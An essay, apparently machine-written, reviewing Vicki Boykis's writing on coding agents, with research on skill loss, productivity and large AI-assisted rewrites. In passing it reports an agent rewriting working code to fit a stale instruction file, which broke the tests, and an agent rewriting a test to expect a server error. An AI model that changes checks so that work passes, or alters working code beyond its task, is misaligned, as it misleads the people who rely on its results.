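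Following instructions too closely can be the bigger danger. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents in projects where the AGENTS.md instruction file was out of date and conflicted with the code. The agents followed the existing code in only about 4% of choices. In 20 of 80 runs, OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file, and in 17 of those runs the project's original tests then failed. Adding one sentence raised agreement with the code to 91.4%. An engineer with some feel for the project would probably have noticed the conflict without that sentence.

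Her last link is to SlopCodeBench, which she summarizes correctly. A later study, *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026), shows how such damage can stay hidden. An agent changed a program that reads schedules, and its version passed the tests, as did the developers' own. But the developers had defined a short name that their later code relied on, and the agent hadn't. When the researchers added that later code to the agent's version, 8 of 10 tests failed. The agent was at a disadvantage, because the developers had written the later code to fit their own version, whereas in a real project someone would have written it to fit the agent's.

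Boykis concludes that people learn mechanical sympathy over a lifetime and that coding agents can't, though "maybe" they will someday. She also admits that a new model could make her examples obsolete before she publishes them. "Can't" is too strong, because the erosion scores of one company's models fell by a third within a few releases. Her practical advice, that people must provide the intuition until agents learn it, fits the evidence well. In several studies, an agent did much better once somebody who understood the problem added the right sentence or check.

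### Large rewrites with an expert in charge

The strongest evidence against her comes from projects far larger than these test tasks. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner, who created the JavaScript runtime Bun, describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, moved about 535,000 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, led most of that work. He put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

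Nobody could do this with agents that only produced mediocre fragments. But rewrites suit agents well, because people have already decided most of what the program should do, and engineers can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. Each project also had an expert in charge who could decide what to port, how to check it and when to reject the agent's work. Nobody repeated either rewrite without the expert, so it's impossible to say how much the supervision contributed. It's also too early to know how easily people will maintain the new code. For now the rewrites show that one knowledgeable person can direct an enormous amount of generated code, which makes it more important to know how people will gain that knowledge.

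### NASA's shift to oversight

That is the subject of the keynote *Build yourself flowers*, where Boykis compares handing work to AI with a change at NASA. Her source is *Elements of Engineering Excellence*, a NASA report from 2012 that grew out of a short course for engineers. It names five root causes of the agency's failures, in no order of priority:

1. Engineers moved from hands-on work to "insight/oversight", and ownership was lacking.
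2. People got used to anomalies and stopped questioning them.
3. They thought less critically and relied too much on procedures and computer codes.
4. Authority became decentralized.
5. The organization and its technology grew more complex.

Boykis concentrates on the first. She calls what happened at NASA "a very easy analogy" for engineers who outsource their work entirely to AI. In NASA's early days, its engineers designed, built and verified a system themselves before they contracted out production. They knew from experience how it worked, so they could question what a contractor delivered. Later they mostly supervised, and the agency lost much of the independent testing and practical knowledge it needed to catch problems.

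The comparison with NASA is a little too easy. NASA's contractors employed engineers, so the knowledge still existed at another company. When an agent writes a program and nobody studies it, there may be nobody who understands it, which is worse. But software is much easier to inspect than a rocket. A team can rerun a program thousands of times, undo a bad change in seconds and have a second agent check the first one's work for faults. The report also lists five causes together, so it can't show how much harm the shift to oversight did by itself. Boykis's own stories fit some of the other causes just as well. For example, an agent that rewrites a test to expect a server error has made an anomaly normal, and an engineer who approves the change because the test now passes is relying too much on procedure.

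The rest of the keynote is about how long mastery takes. Her example is Rachel Ruysch, a Dutch Golden Age artist who painted flowers from the age of 15 into her eighties. Ruysch learned from her father, a botanist, and from the painter Willem van Aelst, and kept returning to the same subject with small changes. Boykis has done something similar with semantic search. In 2013 she was struggling to count words in Python, ten years later she built Viberary, and then Rijksearch in another language. She says Rijksearch took her about a month, and also ten years. The comparison explains well how she acquired her judgement, but the success of one painter and one engineer doesn't rule out a quicker way.

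### What people learn while AI does the work

When AI wrote code for Boykis in Go, a language new to her, she could neither understand nor reproduce it. She blames cognitive offloading, which means leaving the thinking to a tool and so not learning or remembering what was done. In an essay about running a system in production, by contrast, she says the system became "more legible from me having struggled with it" as she fixed one failure after another.

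The best controlled test of this idea is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), in which 52 software engineers, most of them junior, were asked to complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the complete solution. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic says in its summary of the study that the gap in quiz scores was largest on debugging questions, which test a skill people need when they supervise generated code.

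The researchers also watched recordings of how people used the assistant:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Relied on it more and more | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
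| Generated code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked about concepts did about as well as those without AI, and they solved many errors themselves. These groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. The quiz came straight after the task, and the assistant was a chat window running GPT-4o, an old model, not a coding agent. An agent needs even less involvement from the user, so it could plausibly strengthen the effect, but the experiment didn't test that. The result is somewhat more credible because it comes from a company that sells coding tools.

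Other research supports this view, with exceptions. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with help available, then alone again, and those who had asked for help did worse at the end. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Signs that people were using AI in place of practice were associated with slower improvement, except among those on the rosters of elite competitions. A review, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), found effects on unassisted skill that ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive. Results seemed to depend on whether the person or the AI did the thinking, although according to the review this is not established. That is close to Boykis's position, since she objects to handing work over "entirely".

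Whether the loss is worth accepting depends partly on how much time AI saves. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a randomized trial by the research group METR, found that experienced developers took 19% longer on real tasks from their own projects when they were allowed to use AI. A year later, METR (2026) estimated that ten of the same developers took 18% less time with AI and that 47 new ones took 4% less, though neither result ruled out a small slowdown.

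METR itself distrusts the newer figures. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held some tasks back from the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI, so it probably missed the tasks where AI helps most. People's own estimates are much higher. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents thought AI had doubled the value of their work, but METR's staff, who know how badly people judge this, gave the lowest estimates of any group. The time savings are probably real by now, and an expert who already understands the system may lose little by letting AI write the code, but a beginner has more to lose.

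Boykis offers a remedy in *Antidote* (March 2026), a short post for people who enjoy the process of building and feel that the industry now treats their thinking as unnecessary. She tells them to do things that aren't efficient, such as building something from scratch, reading programming books on paper, working out a problem on the back of an envelope and mentoring a colleague. She also suggests that they take apart a transformer, down to the attention mechanism, and explain it back to themselves.

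This advice is mostly encouragement, and nobody has tested it as a training program. But it has people fix their own errors and check their own understanding, and both were associated with better scores in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. The difficulty is that it takes time, which either engineers or their employers have to provide. Engineers can follow most of the advice on a free evening, but they lose the skill at work, where deadlines reward the fastest way to finish. NASA's report said the organization was responsible for restoring a culture of hands-on work.

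## How have her use of AI and her view of it changed?

Boykis uses AI for much more than she did in 2023, but she has become less sure what it means for her profession. Readers can follow both changes from project to project on her blog, where she has noted which tools she tried, what she used them for, and where they fell short.

### First tests of ChatGPT

Three months after ChatGPT appeared, Boykis (2023) admitted in *What should you use ChatGPT for?* that it seemed to have come out of nowhere, even though she worked in machine learning. She had read about people using it to learn programming languages, write essays and dispute parking tickets, but couldn't think of a use for it herself.

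She first tried ChatGPT on code. It made a syntax mistake on a basic question about Python dictionaries. She then asked it why a program for finding the longest prefix shared by a list of words didn't work. A correct program compares the first letters of all the words, then the second letters, and stops where they differ, so "flower", "flow" and "flight" give "fl". If it finds no difference, it has to return the whole shortest word. ChatGPT overlooked the return statement for that case.

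Boykis could catch both mistakes because she already knew the answers. Her next request, for a version of Word2Vec written in PyTorch, was harder to check because that machine learning library was fairly new to her and she had found no standard example online. ChatGPT gave her most of what she needed, and she had to work out the rest herself. She pointed out that someone learning a subject must either trust the answer or look it up elsewhere, which means searching anyway.

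She concluded that nobody should use ChatGPT like a search engine, as she had been doing out of habit, typing a question into a box and expecting one correct result. But she also recalled Marcia Bates, a researcher who compared searching to picking berries, because people collect useful bits from a series of queries and change the question as they go. Search engine users had needed this kind of patience for twenty-five years and had learned to work around the engines' faults.

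Boykis settled on three rules for herself:

1. Give ChatGPT tasks that she would check by hand anyway, and that are easy to inspect.
2. Use it to get started on technical topics that she will later rewrite.
3. Assume that the first result won't be the final one, and that refining it may add manual work.

Drawing a chart was the task that best suited these rules. She was writing a machine learning paper in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and wanted a clean copy of a blurry diagram. After some back and forth, ChatGPT produced the code for it. It also added a caption that linked two unrelated charts, which she noticed only because she was reading closely.

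Some of the mistakes she had collected already seemed fixed when she published the post, and she warned that the facts might change again within a month. Her list is therefore weak evidence even about ChatGPT in early 2023. The rules have lasted better because they depend on whether the user can check the work.

### Local models and a habit of waiting

In *Everything I did in 2024*, which she posted in January 2025, Boykis describes most of her LLM use as "basically code search". This is close to what she had warned against less than two years earlier, but it fits her rules because a programmer can run code to see whether it works.

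At work, she had spent 2024 on Lumigator, Mozilla.ai's evaluation platform. For her own use, she had switched from Anthropic's Claude to a model from the French company Mistral, which she ran on her own computer with a chat page that felt nearly identical to Claude's. After a year of this, she was still "having a hard time" seeing what LLMs were useful for, in general and for her. She read other people's accounts of how they used LLMs and compared them with academic papers on older language tasks such as classification and translation.

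Boykis still had quite a narrow view of what the models were for. In *Why are we using LLMs as calculators?* (November 2024), she asked why people kept giving multiplication problems to systems that are good at summaries, translations and poems. One reason she gave is that people have always wanted machines to count for them. The other is that they want to find out whether an LLM can reason its way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and don't really need a new calculator. The second turned out to be a good reason to run such tests. Models have since proved open theorems, so her list of suitable tasks was soon too short.

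She found the number of new models, platforms and dramas excessive. Her rule was to follow the news every day, mostly ignore it, and keep paying attention to anything people were still mentioning two or three months later. She admitted that this did not fit well with her other advice, to be "always playing around with stuff".

The two are compatible if the first is about what to rely on and the second about what to try on a free evening. An individual engineer usually loses little by waiting a few months, and avoids learning tools that disappear. But the rule measures how long people talk about a product, which a company with enough money can influence. It also works only because other people try things early and report back.

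Later in January 2025 she described how she had used LLMs for GitFeed, a small app connected to the social network Bluesky. It was her first working project after learning Go and JavaScript the previous fall. Free local models, which run on a personal computer, handled about 95% of her requests, and Claude handled the rest. The local models were therefore enough for most requests from an experienced engineer on a small project. The figure doesn't show how much each model contributed, since the requests that went to Claude could have been the hardest.

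GitFeed also fits Boykis's forecast, made that month, that LLMs would be used alongside traditional machine learning systems rather than replace them. She argued that companies need models specialized for tasks such as scanning legal documents, while LLMs came out of academic labs that wanted models to generalize. In recommendation systems, for example, she expected LLMs to help with the cold-start problem. A conventional recommender learns from what people click, so it has no useful data about new items or new users. An LLM can at least identify a new item's topic from its description.

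### The colleagues in her head

At the end of 2024 Boykis was confident that LLMs would not replace developers. She gave her reasons in *Write code with your Alphabet Radio on*, where she labels eleven sources of good advice A to K and imagines them as a radio station that plays while she works. In comments on her code over many years, B has told her that passing the tests isn't enough if other people can't read the code. E tells her to break a problem into smaller and smaller pieces until it makes sense. G and H tell her to start without machine learning if she can.

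Boykis already described generated code as an average of public code, as she would again in "I want to see the claw", and added that models were never trained on the elegant code on companies' private servers. She didn't claim that her own code was precious, and wrote that all code eventually gets thrown away. She had started her career without a team, unsure why her work was inefficient, and thought that only repeated contact with good developers had helped. She wrote that she would start to worry when LLMs could give advice as good as her radio's.

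That condition is easier to meet than she probably intended. Any current model can recite this advice on request and apply much of it when reviewing a short program, but she values the radio because it plays without anyone asking for it. Following the advice through a long job is also harder, as her examples in "Mechanical sympathy" and the results of SlopCodeBench show.

### Wider use in 2025, and a correction

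In August 2025 Boykis used Claude to add a search feature to her blog. The work took several passes, in line with her third rule from 2023. Otherwise the job suited an LLM well. The feature was small, a failure would have harmed nobody, and she could test it by typing in a query. She had also built search engines for years and could recognize a bad result.

The following month she corrected one of her own statements about embeddings, which are lists of numbers. Embeddings of 200 to 300 numbers, or dimensions, had been common when she wrote about them in 2023. By 2025, she reported, they ranged from 768 dimensions to 4,096 and beyond. Much of the growth came from the switch to transformers, because an embedding is usually as long as the lists of numbers the model uses internally. BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, splits its attention mechanism into 12 heads of 64 numbers each,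 which makes 768.

Longer embeddings can hold finer distinctions, but they take more memory to store and more computation to compare. At four bytes per number, embeddings for the Rijksmuseum's 800,000 objects would take up just under 1 GB with 300 dimensions and about 13 GB with 4,096. Comparing two of the longer embeddings would take nearly 14 times as many multiplications as comparing two of the shorter ones. An engineer who relied on the old figure could badly underestimate the memory a search engine needs.

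The correction limits her claim that the fundamentals of machine learning stay the same. Her explanation of what an embedding is and how a program compares two of them did not need to change, but a number that engineers use for planning was out of date in about two years. A reader who studied only the works on her reading list, which she chose because they would not age, would have missed the change.

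By December 2025 she was uneasy about how much help she was getting from AI. She wrote in her review of the year that too much assistance made her feel she was losing her own context window. In her Amsterdam keynote, she had used that term for the store of knowledge she told engineers to build and defend. In 2023 she had seen hype and the flood of new terms as the threat to it, but now the threat came from tools that she had chosen and that worked. She was reporting a feeling, not a measurement, although Shen and Tamkin's experiment is consistent with it.

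### What she delegated in Rijksearch

Her fullest account of working with AI is about Rijksearch, the museum search engine she described in April 2026. She used AI to build the front end (the part users see), format data and answer her questions about Go, but not to choose the architecture.

The division follows her old rule about checking. She could judge a web page by looking at it and formatted data by reading a few records. When she asked questions about Go, she did the thinking herself, like the participants in Shen and Tamkin's study who asked only about concepts. A poor choice of architecture is harder to notice because it may not cause trouble until the rest of the program depends on it.

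The Go code that a model wrote for her, and that she couldn't reproduce, is a more awkward case. She had already learned some Go in 2024 and finished a project in it. She could run the code to see whether it worked, which would have satisfied her 2023 rules, but by 2026 she also wanted to be able to write it again herself. That standard is sensible for a side project she built partly to learn, though it would waste time on a script that somebody will use once and delete.

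A current model would very probably have suggested the same architecture Boykis chose herself, because the two-tower design is standard for this kind of search. But if she had left the choice to a model, she would have known less about the system when she had to track down the "boat" fault.

### Whether the profession is still worth practising

In January 2025, Boykis wrote that the older machine learning skills were "more valuable than ever", because engineers without them were struggling to build on unpredictable models. Fifteen months later, she opened her Charlottesville keynote by saying that she no longer knew whether to call herself a data scientist, a machine learning engineer or an AI engineer. She asked whether machine learning engineering was still worth doing, and whether it was still worth doing well when companies mostly want a prototype quickly. She said that this angst, which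 other people shared, had arisen in the previous six months.

This is the clearest change in her outlook. She still answers yes to both questions, but for different reasons. The practical one is that technical excellence prevents engineering, product and cost problems. She also says that software is a craft that takes time to learn, and that striving for mastery is part of being human. Better models could weaken the practical reason if they can prevent the same problems. They can't do much to weaken the argument about striving for mastery, but that is a reason for a person to become good at something and doesn't oblige an employer to pay for it. An engineer worried about having a job would get less comfort from the keynote than from the January 2025 post.

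Boykis's refusal to let AI write for her has hardly changed. In 2023 she called her ideas and the way she expresses them the most precious things she has, and said that working on a text changes what she thinks. The post in which she said this changed direction when she was halfway through writing it. Her AI policy also treats writing as a way of thinking something through, and she prefers to struggle with a subject until it is clear to her.

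By her own account, Boykis spent two months writing a draft of the keynote by hand and 45 minutes recording a practice run, which the speech recognition model Whisper transcribed on her own computer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then took about ten minutes to divide the transcript into paragraphs and the slides into separate images. She spent another three hours correcting the text paragraph by paragraph. In 2023 she had found hardly any use for AI in her writing. By 2026 she was using it for the clerical work, though she still supplied the ideas and put in most of the hours.

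### Back in Philadelphia

In October 2026 she gave a talk at DataPhilly, a meetup for people who work with data. Boykis (2026) explains in *Slides on retrieval and ranking with ONNX inference* that the organizers let her pick any topic, and she chose searching with embeddings, how smaller models compare with general ones, and the delays users experience while a model runs. ONNX is a common file format for machine learning models. An engineer can train a model with one set of tools, convert it to ONNX and run it with another, which is often faster, though the conversion takes work and can fail on unusual parts of a model.

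She announced no change in her view of LLMs there, and her topic fits her forecast that specialized models would still be used. The audience asked about the tradeoffs between hosting a model and paying for access to someone else's, a decision she had faced when she moved from Claude to Mistral. Twelve days earlier she had posted an interview titled *How to Learn ML in 2026*, so she was still publicly treating machine learning as something to learn.

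Boykis had last spoken at DataPhilly in 2013, when she was a junior analyst frustrated by how hard it was to get at data. She writes that she solved this by spending more than ten years becoming a developer.
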